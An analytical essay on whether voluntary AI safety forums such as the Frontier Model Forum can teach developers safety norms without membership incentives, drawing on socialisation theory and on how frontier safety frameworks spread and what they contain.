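# Teaching safety norms to AI developers through voluntary forums that offer no membership incentives

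## What it means to teach norms without membership incentives

In a voluntary safety forum, AI developers choose to meet repeatedly to work out how they should handle the dangers of their models. The forum has no power to compel its members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Such a forum tries to spread safety norms, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

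A trade bloc can require a country to change its laws before joining because the country wants the benefits of membership. A leading AI developer can train a model, sell access to it and raise money for the next one without belonging to any forum. If a safety forum required it to hold back a product before joining, the developer would probably just stay out. So if these forums change what developers do, they must do it through the example of other members, praise and criticism, and argument.

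Much of the thinking about this problem comes from the study of international relations, where organisations deal with governments they cannot compel. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, observed that campaigners can rarely coerce powerful states into adopting a norm and have to persuade them. Unlike a state, an AI developer can lose customers to competitors and go bankrupt, so findings about governments need care when applied to it. Companies can still be targets of norm campaigns. Finnemore and Sikkink write almost entirely about states, but they mention activists who went straight to a firm in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers.

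### Norms and socialisation

Finnemore and Sikkink report general agreement that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because the standard depends on identity, people may expect a frontier AI company to test whether its model can help build a weapon, but nobody expects this of a company that sells spam filters. Norms differ from other rules because people judge one another by them. They disapprove of those who break a norm and praise those who follow it, though following a norm that everyone takes for granted draws no reaction.

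A norm can therefore exist while somebody is breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States kept using them, but its officials felt obliged to explain why, which is evidence that they recognised the emerging norm against mines. Similarly, a developer that skips the usual tests and then publishes a long defence of the decision has broken a norm but also confirmed that it exists. It would be more worrying if the developer skipped the tests and saw no need to mention it, because that would suggest it didn't recognise the norm.

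Socialisation is the process by which an actor comes to follow such norms lastingly. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel, 2005) defines it as "a process of inducting actors into the norms and rules of a given community". The longer passage from Checkel, quoted in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States* (Acharya, 2011), describes the outcome as sustained compliance that does not depend on any particular set of material rewards or penalties. This makes the definition useful for studying a forum that offers no membership incentives. A developer that tests its models only while a government contract requires it has not been socialised, though it may test them reliably for the length of the contract.

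In Checkel's account, the actor also changes how it decides. It moves from a "logic of consequences", choosing by what each option will bring, to a "logic of appropriateness", choosing by what an actor of its kind does in such a situation. Suppose two developers each delay a release by a month to finish their safety tests. The delays look the same from outside, but managers at the first company chose to delay because they estimated that a scandal would do more damage than losing a month's sales. Nobody at the second company made that estimate, because the company does not release untested models.

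Acharya warns that "appropriate" here means socially appropriate, which need not be morally right. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery also rested on norms, and that the people who promoted those norms thought them good. Socialisation does not guarantee that a forum will teach the norms an outsider would want. Developers who meet every month could just as well teach one another that criticising a competitor's release is inappropriate.

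Acharya also describes socialisation as an established group teaching newcomers, and this part of the definition fits AI less well. In a forum founded by the leading developers, the members write the norms that they are supposed to learn, so it is not obvious who is teaching whom. In a later review of the research, *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, Checkel (2013) complains that scholars too often treated the targets of socialisation as passive, when targets resist and sometimes teach their teachers. He also notes that everyone agrees the process takes time but that the earlier research never settled how much, which makes it hard to apply to an industry with short product cycles.

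### Playing the role and believing in it

Socialisation is complete when an actor internalises a norm, following it because it seems right or obvious and no longer calculating whether to comply. Many actors stop short of that, and researchers have named the points where they stop.

Checkel distinguishes two types of socialisation. In Type I, an actor learns what the group expects and behaves accordingly, whether or not it likes or agrees with the role. Conscious role playing replaces conscious calculation. In Type II, the actor accepts the norm as the right thing to do, and may take on the group's interests or even its identity. A Type I developer publishes a risk report with each model because that is what serious developers do, though its staff may privately think the report is useless. Staff at a Type II developer would be uneasy about releasing a model without one.

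The line between Type I and self-interest is blurred. Acharya, summarising Checkel's distinction, at one point describes Type I as the result of instrumental calculation, but his own comparison of the types places it under the logic of appropriateness. Checkel's version is clearer. Under it, a developer that adopts a norm because it calculates that the norm will bring good publicity has not reached even Type I. It may do so later, if it keeps following the norm out of routine after it has stopped calculating the benefit.

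Acharya thinks the two types leave out the most common case in Asia. He proposes a Type III, in which an actor behaves both instrumentally and normatively, more or less permanently. It looks for the best fit between its own interest and the group's purpose, learns roles that it agrees with, and moves at a pace it finds comfortable. It may commit on one subject and hold out on another. Viet Nam is one of his main cases, along with India and China. It had invaded Cambodia and supported communist movements in neighbouring countries. It ended its occupation in 1989, joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1995, and became one of the firmest defenders of ASEAN's norm of non-interference. India moved from protectionism towards open trade without fully accepting it.

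Type III is a plausible description of a company, perhaps more so than of a state, since managers who stopped looking after their company's interest would soon be replaced. Acharya's evidence for it is weaker than his conclusion. He calls the shifts irreversible, yet he also says it is still unclear whether they amount to a real change of interests and identities. In both countries, a domestic economic crisis preceded the policy change. Viet Nam also had material reasons to join ASEAN, including foreign investment and some diplomatic cover in its territorial dispute with China. His cases therefore show norms and incentives working together, so we cannot tell from them how much the norms would have achieved alone.

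### Nothing to offer, and no way to exclude

A membership incentive is any material gain from being admitted to a body, or any loss from being kept out of it or expelled. Kelley (2010), in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, contrasts "clubs", which set strict criteria for entry, with "convoys", which admit every state in the region. Only a club can use membership conditionality, which makes admission depend on a stated change in behaviour, as the European Union has done with its applicants. A convoy has to influence its members after admitting them. Kelley judges that the tools available before admission are generally more effective, so a forum that lacks them starts from a weaker position.

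When people say such a forum "has no leverage", they conflate two conditions: it may have nothing to offer that anyone much wants, or it may offer something valuable but be unable to withhold it.

The Council of Europe, which promotes democracy and human rights, comes close to being a body with little to offer its members. It can reject applicants and has demanded changes from them, but Kelley notes that its benefits do not match those of the European Union. Part of its appeal also comes from the Union, since no state has ever joined the Union without first joining the Council. Without that link, the Council could still reject applicants, but membership would offer them much less.

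ASEAN is an example of an organization that offered valuable membership but could not withhold it. Viet Nam's reasons for joining show that membership was worth having. Yet when Myanmar's human rights record became an issue, members threatened only to delay ratifying a common agreement until it improved, a much milder step than expulsion. Kelley reports that all of them had ratified the agreement within a year, although Myanmar had made no progress.

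A safety forum for AI may face both conditions, and fixing the first would not remove the second. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" to a norm if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A ban on land mines achieves little if no country that produces them joins. Similarly, a forum that expelled the developer of the most capable model would exclude from its discussions the company whose conduct matters most. Every member knows this, including that developer, so the threat of expulsion is hard to believe.

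### A simple accounting

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep these considerations apart. It is an illustration only; nobody has measured the quantities in it. Say that a developer keeps a costly norm when

M + S + P > C

Here M is the material value of forum membership, S is the value the developer places on its standing among peers, P is its own preference for the norm, and C is the burden of keeping the norm, in delay, staff and lost sales.

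M should count only what the developer would lose by dropping the norm. If membership is worth V, and breaking the norm would end the membership with probability q, then M is q times V. M is therefore near zero if the body has nothing to offer (V is near zero) or cannot exclude members (q is near zero), but the two cases need different remedies. A forum that adds benefits for its members, such as shared research or early warning of security flaws, raises V. This does nothing for the norm while q is zero, because a member that ignores the norm still gets the benefits.

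Without membership incentives, M is near zero, so S and P have to sustain the norm. Copying, social influence and persuasion could help. Copying would mostly lower C, since a developer that adopts another's testing procedure doesn't have to design one. In the purest case, the developer copies without weighing costs and benefits at all. Social influence would raise S by tying the esteem of other developers to the norm. Persuasion would raise P, or correct an exaggerated estimate of C, by giving decision-makers reasons that they come to accept. Checkel has a slightly different list, made up of strategic calculation (which would include M), role playing and "normative suasion" (another term for persuasion).

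The inequality is limited because it describes an actor that weighs up its options, and a developer that has fully internalised a norm no longer does so. For such a developer, P is just a value assigned by an outside observer, large enough to exceed any cost that has come up so far.

### Why compliance does not reveal its cause

Let C be 10 and M zero. One developer has an S of 8 and a P of 4; another has an S of 1 and a P of 11. Both totals come to 12, and both developers keep the norm. Now suppose that the other members lose interest, so that S falls to zero everywhere. The first developer drops the norm and the second keeps it. An observer who had recorded only who complied, in the good years, could not have predicted which would be which. (If C rose to 15, both would drop it. Conviction has its price too.)

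Countries gave women the vote for different reasons, which cannot be inferred from the fact that they adopted the same reform. According to the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, no country before 1930 did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. The first twenty states took more than eighty years from the start of campaigning to adopt women's suffrage, but about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, and countries now adopted it even without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink associate the early phase of a norm with persuasion and the later phase with imitation, which they attribute to a mixture of pressure to conform, desire for legitimacy and leaders' self-esteem.

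It is also possible that none of the processes was at work. Checkel points out that many studies of how armies instil military values did not check whether recruits held those values before they enlisted. The developers that join a safety forum may also have cared about safety already, with a high P from the start, in which case their good conduct would not be evidence that the forum works. Kelley raises a similar doubt about the Organization of American States. Its members did converge on democracy, but many of its activities in support of democratic norms began only after they had become democracies on their own.

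Strategic behaviour may not reveal which developers are unconvinced by a norm. Johnston (2005) argues in *Conclusions and Extensions* that actors whom a group has socialised deeply may behave more strategically precisely because they are true believers. A developer that lobbies for a law to impose its own testing norm on competitors may want to burden them, but it may equally think the norm is so important that everyone should be under it. Both motives can exist in the same company, or in the same executive.

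The reasons people give for their behaviour are better evidence. Checkel suggests that people who have internalised a norm through teaching should tend to tell interviewers, without reflection, that this is just how they do things. He recommends interviews, memoirs and close tracing of decisions, and he faults older research on political attitudes for using fixed-choice questionnaires to study a process. At an AI company, most of the relevant evidence will be in internal documents and staff memories.

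## The AI safety forums and what membership in them is worth

The Frontier Model Forum is the existing body closest to the voluntary forum described in the previous section. It has published a lot that is relevant to V, the value of membership to a developer, but almost nothing about q, the probability that breaking a norm would end that membership.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after all four signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the forum's *Publications*. In June 2026, the forum's director named the same six companies as its members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

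The Frontier Model Forum's founders began with four aims. One was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, according to the copy of the founding announcement on Longterm Wiki. The forum's *Our mission* now lists three narrower mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The forum concentrates on severe dangers, chiefly that AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Updates* page lists five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear matters, the security of AI systems, and frontier safety frameworks (the policies in which developers tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards).

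The forum is legally the type of non-profit that American trade associations use, but it does not lobby, so it lacks one of the usual benefits of trade association membership. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees Meserole. Any decision to discipline a member would presumably fall to this board, which includes representatives of that member and its competitors.

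The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a copy from 2024, lists three criteria for admission. A developer must show the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have a record on safety, which means having publicly acknowledged the risks of frontier models, published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supported outside research and evaluations, and set up a review process that can delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must promise to take part in workshops and to fund the forum's safety work for at least three years.

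The forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer whose newest model is eleven months behind the leader's could still qualify. The founding announcement defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that would have admitted only the leading developer. The forum widened the definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. Even so, only Amazon and Meta have joined the founders.

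On paper, the criteria are a form of membership conditionality, and in Kelley's terms the forum is a club. Some of the criteria concern conduct that matters. For example, a company that had never let a safety review delay a product would have to set up a review that could. But the founders wrote the criteria for themselves, and only two companies, Amazon and Meta, have had to meet them since. It is unclear whether either changed anything to get in. The forum also describes no check after admission on whether members still meet the criteria, and no procedure for removing those that don't.

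Members' conduct matches one of the forum's aims. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a frontier safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. All six had also promised governments such a framework in the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, so the forum doesn't deserve all the credit and may deserve none.

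### What members get for their fees

Most of what the forum produces is available to everyone. Between its founding and July 2026, it published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) to the security of AI agents. Developers can download all of them without paying a fee. This is the right policy for a body that wants safer practices to spread, but it means these documents give developers no reason to join, or to behave well in order to stay.

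The AI Safety Fund, through which the forum pays for outside research, made its first grants in 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025. Meserole told Congress that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security. This money goes to researchers and is a cost of membership.

Members do help write the documents, which has some material value. A shared standard costs a company little to follow if it already does what the standard requires. The Frontier Model Forum also contributes to formal standards work, so practices its members agree on may later reach companies that had no part in the discussion. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is one document that members can influence. The framework rates jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, by how much capability they unlock,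 how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to find and use. Outsiders may comment until 21 December 2026, but the forum will review the comments in consultation with its members. A developer whose safeguards are prone to one sort of jailbreak would prefer to take part in that consultation.

Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the announcement, which includes no statement from Meta. Meta's press office may simply have been slow, but the omission shows that a company can belong to a forum without visibly taking part in everything the forum does.

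### The information-sharing agreement

Membership also gives a developer access to confidential information from its rivals. The forum's founders asked it in 2023 to build a secure channel for sharing it, but the members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what members could share and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the forum tried a simpler arrangement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew.

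The agreement covers three categories of information. Members can report weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data. They can report threats, such as the methods of a group trying to break into a developer's systems. They can also report "capabilities of concern", for instance that a model can now help with a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks. At this stage, only forum members can take part.

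Two legal worries had to be dealt with first: competitors who exchange information may violate antitrust law, and a company that describes a flaw in its model may give away trade secrets. The announcement mentions "necessary legal protections" without describing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) gives more detail. A company may use the information it receives for only nine purposes, including detecting threats, evaluating models, planning for incidents and improving safeguards. So if Microsoft received jailbreaks from Google, it could train its own model to resist them but could not use them to make the model better at writing advertisements. It is hard to see how the forum would discover a breach, since an engineer who has read a rival's report can't forget what it said.

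After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In the May brief, the forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member companies.

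These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them. The forum has not said how many reports members made, which companies made them, or what changed as a result. A member that kept its most alarming discovery to itself would look the same in the progress update as one that shared everything. The forum has a good reason to keep the contents secret, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, but it is less obvious why it could not publish how many reports each member made.

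The agreement is entirely voluntary. It lets developers share their findings with each other, and nothing in the forum's accounts suggests that it requires them to. The forum defends this approach in its May brief, arguing that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting to governments.

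The argument is sound, but it implies that the forum would find it hard to enforce norms. Suppose a developer admits that it released a model before it finished testing, and that the model turned out to be dangerous. If the other members respond by threatening its membership, they will probably not hear such an admission again. A forum that depends on candour therefore has a reason to be lenient with members who confess, and confessions are the way it is most likely to learn that a member has broken a norm.

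### Sharing information about copied models

The best-known use of the channel concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies routinely do this legitimately with their own models. The leading American developers object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which a rival does this to their models on a large scale and against their terms of service.

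OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about model copying on 12 February 2026, the same day Google's threat researchers published a report on it. Anthropic raised the subject publicly on 23 February, when the forum also issued a brief. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect copying attempts by Chinese competitors. It called the collaboration rare.

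Meserole argued to Congress that distillation is a safety threat because the student model acquires the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards, and if its developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. Distillation also costs the American companies money, because a competitor can offer something similar without paying for the original research. Both reasons could have brought the companies together, and we can't tell from the reports how much each one mattered.

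This episode is therefore not evidence that the forum has taught its members a norm, because they cooperated against outsiders when doing so was probably good for business. A harder test would be whether a member warns the others about a danger in its own model when the warning is likely to reduce its sales. The forum has not reported any such warning.

Members may also be unsure what the law allows them to share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Competition authorities might want to know when rivals jointly decide which customers look suspicious, even if the rivals have a good reason.

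### Whether threat information is a membership incentive

The forum gives its members access to threat information, which fits the definition of a membership incentive. Only members receive the information, it can save them work and embarrassment, and a developer that left would lose access to it.

The value of the information that members share is uncertain. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so an early warning could prevent a damaging incident. But developers also learn about jailbreaks from their own tests and from outside researchers, and Meserole mentions that many have voluntary channels with the American government. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has competed with the forum's members for years without belonging to it. If the information were indispensable, xAI would have had a strong reason to apply.

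The larger problem is that developers don't keep any safety norm for the sake of this access. Suppose that, on the scale used earlier, access is worth 5 to a developer and the burden of keeping a norm is 10. If breaking the norm carries a 2% chance of losing membership, then M is 0.02 times 5, or 0.1, and the developer can ignore it. If expulsion were certain, M would rise to 5, half the burden of the norm. Standing and conviction would then have to supply the remaining 5, rather than 9.9.

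There are good reasons to think the probability is low. Members contribute reports as well as receiving them, so a forum that expelled OpenAI would lose the company's reports and fees. Worse, OpenAI's models would stay on the market with flaws that the other members knew about and OpenAI did not. The public, who had done nothing wrong, would be most exposed to this punishment. A trade bloc doesn't have this problem, because a country that loses its tariff preferences doesn't become more dangerous to its neighbours' citizens.

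In its February 2026 update, the forum announced that it would pilot information sharing with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers. This seems sensible, because a warning protects more people if more developers receive it. But a company that can get the warnings without joining has less to gain from membership, and an expelled member would have less to lose. The forum therefore can't share threat information in the way that best protects the public and also use access to it as a reward for membership.

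Members could still use a milder sanction by sharing less with a company that leaked a report, or that took information for two years and contributed none. They could do this without a vote, and the company might not be able to prove it. This reciprocity could sustain norms of sharing information and keeping it confidential. It would do much less to sustain a norm such as testing before release, since a developer that skips its tests may still provide very useful information about jailbreaks.

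### Other bodies

The Partnership on AI is older and much broader than the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it has grown to more than a hundred organisations, including universities, news organisations and civil-society groups. It brings companies together with some of their critics, while the forum's six members are all companies. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing large models safely. Non-members can read this guidance, as they can the forum's briefs.

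Leaving the partnership appears to do members little harm. Baidu, its first Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020 without any obvious damage to its business. The digital rights group Access Now also resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. This was the judgement of one disappointed member, which may have missed some changes, but Access Now had taken part in the discussions.

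China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is much closer to government. Its secretariat is in a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed the alliance's safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open with the public. Because the alliance is a standing body, it can revisit these pledges with the same companies.

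The companies signed voluntarily, but Chinese developers already need government approval for many of their public products and may reasonably suspect that officials will notice who signed. If so, the membership incentive is the ministry's goodwill, and it would be hard to tell whether a signatory kept its promises because of the alliance's norms. Of these bodies, the Chinese alliance may have the strongest hold over its members and also be the poorest test of whether norms work on their own.

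Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco were among roughly 35 founding partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that xAI was another, and that the alliance starts from the premise that open tools make AI safer. Eight days after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members. A body that grows this fast is probably not examining each applicant's safety record closely, so it looks like a convoy in Kelley's terms.

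Three members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to want something stricter. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch a self-regulating body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

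The plan is modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels largely loses its business. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body, and the reports have not specified what powers the new authority would have. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese summary of the same story, adds that the founders had not decided who could be a member and did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations. Some in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

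Both objections could be right. If customers demanded an authority's approval, membership would finally have a value that could be taken away, so the founders could use it against rivals. Without that demand, the authority would be just another place to meet.

### Who belongs, and what has changed since October 2026

Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which suggests that joining one body does not commit a company to a single view of safety. xAI and Nvidia are outside the Frontier Model Forum but belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and the Chinese developers are also outside the forum. Since Baidu left the Partnership on AI, no body described here has brought the leading American and Chinese developers together for regular work.

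xAI and Nvidia did join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in signing a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they do, these meetings could become the first forum in which xAI has to explain its safety practices to the companies it competes with.

Most of the news since then has been about signed declarations. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories, and reports that Google and Meta did not sign and that no one had explained how the commitments would be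 enforced. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Neither document creates a forum, though regular meetings between the King and the same executives might come close to one.

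| Body | Members | What membership gives | Could it expel a member, and would that hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Confidential threat information; a hand in writing shared practices | It has published no procedure. Expulsion would hurt somewhat, but would also hurt the remaining members and the public |
| Partnership on AI | More than 100 companies, universities, news organisations and civil-society groups | Discussion with researchers and critics | Expulsion would probably hurt little, judging by the members that left |
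| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (China) | Chinese companies; 17 signed the 2024 safety commitments, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei | Contact with a ministry's research institute; possibly official goodwill | Unclear. It could hurt if officials took notice |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120, including Microsoft, Nvidia and, reportedly, xAI | A part in building shared tools and guidelines | Unclear. It would probably hurt little, since open tools stay open |
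| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; other membership undecided | A say in standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Powers not announced. It would hurt if customers or governments came to require the authority's approval |

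## Copying other developers' safety practices

A company that starts building powerful models has to answer questions it may never have faced, such as which dangers to test for and who may stop a launch. Another developer has usually published answers already, and adopting them is quicker than working out its own and looks respectable. Copying, which researchers call mimicking, means adopting what others do because it is the available example, without weighing its merits.

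Copying a safety document can later change a company's conduct by creating routines. If the document requires a test before each launch, the company has to appoint someone to run it. That person gets a budget and a seat in launch meetings, and after a few years colleagues may regard the test as an ordinary part of launching a model, even though nobody persuaded them to. But the company may also publish the document on its website and continue launching models as before, which researchers call decoupling.

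### What ASEAN took from Europe

Katsumata (2010), in *Mimetic adoption and norm diffusion*, argues that ASEAN's members copied their newer security norms from Europe. They took up confidence-building measures, preventive diplomacy and conflict resolution, which the states in the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) already practised. On Katsumata's account, they wanted to be seen as legitimate modern states, and they wanted ASEAN and the ASEAN Regional Forum, the wider security body ASEAN founded in 1993, to be seen as legitimate security institutions.

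ASEAN's members were selective about what they copied from the OSCE. The OSCE's members can act against a government without its consent, and they used this rule to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. Katsumata expected ASEAN to do without such a rule. The wording also became milder. A 1995 ASEAN paper proposed "conflict-resolution mechanisms" for the Regional Forum, but at China's request the chairman's statement that year referred to "approaches to conflicts" instead.

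Copying for legitimacy is close to social influence because the copier has an audience in mind, but the copier may act even if nobody praises or criticises it. Katsumata also cites the political scientist Kurt Weyland's objection that if states copy to look legitimate, a new policy should spread explosively as soon as it appears. We can try this test on AI developers, since we know roughly when they published their safety frameworks.

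### How the safety framework spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

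Anthropic hoped that other companies would introduce policies similar to its own. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The company has an interest in this account, but outside researchers also say that many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Sixteen companies then made safety commitments to the UK and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and four more signed later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

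METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found three published frameworks in August 2024, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve. The new ones came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (with a draft) and Nvidia. In December 2025 the number was still twelve.

Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories were among the six with no framework.

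These dates fit Weyland's prediction badly. Only two companies followed Anthropic in the first eleven months. Nine more followed in the next seven months, after making a public promise, and then the spread stopped. The promise probably explains the timing better than copying does, but copying explains how so many companies could produce the same kind of document so quickly. METR's *Published company policies* offers developers example drafts and help writing their own. The Frontier Model Forum issued briefs on the components of a framework in November 2024 and on thresholds in February 2025.

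### What the copies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The first three frameworks contain all nine. Looking at the later frameworks separately shows which elements their developers adopted and which they left out.

| Element | Found in how many of the nine later frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 |
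| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 9 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 4 |

The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. If a frontier safety framework is a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, these three don't qualify. Cohere's also has no conditions for halting development or deployment, although the company signed the Seoul commitments.

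The elements that every later adopter included are fairly easy to promise. Copying a framework's text doesn't reduce the losses from a delayed launch, so a developer has a reason to leave out the conditions for halting. Security is an exception, since protecting a model from thieves is expensive and eight of the nine promised it. However, developers would want this protection anyway, because a stolen model is also a commercial loss. As in ASEAN, those that copied were most likely to leave out the parts that could be used against them.

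A framework that includes an element may still handle it poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100%. One researcher scored each criterion, and others then reviewed the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

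The benchmark for these very low scores comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so a comparison within the AI industry is more useful for judging how well copying has worked. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore improve a great deal just by copying one another more thoroughly.

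Developers could gain most from copying each other's governance provisions, such as rules on who can overrule a launch and who audits the process. The best governance provisions combined would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined would score only 39%. A company can borrow the idea of a chief risk officer from a bank, but there may not yet be a good method for deciding how much risk from a new model is acceptable.

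Some of the best provisions come from companies that are not at the frontier. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of its compliance and scores 90% on that criterion, though SaferAI isn't a neutral judge because it helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

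The frameworks also share gaps. None commits its company to a process for finding kinds of danger it has not already listed, and all score below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. Most cover between two and four kinds of risk without explaining the choice. We would expect this if companies copied someone else's list without weighing it, but companies working with the same immature science could also reach the same list independently, and the Seoul commitments asked them all for similar things.

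The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which includes developers that never signed the Seoul commitments, also gives low grades. In December 2025 its grades for safety frameworks were C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and xAI, and F for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had no frameworks at the time.

### Whether a copied framework changes a decision

METR and SaferAI compared documents, which doesn't show whether any launch would have gone differently without them. Convincing evidence could come, for example, from a company that copied a threshold into its framework and had a model cross it a year later. The minutes of the launch meeting would show that the sales team wanted to release on schedule, but managers delayed because the framework required a safeguard that wasn't ready. Companies rarely publish such minutes.

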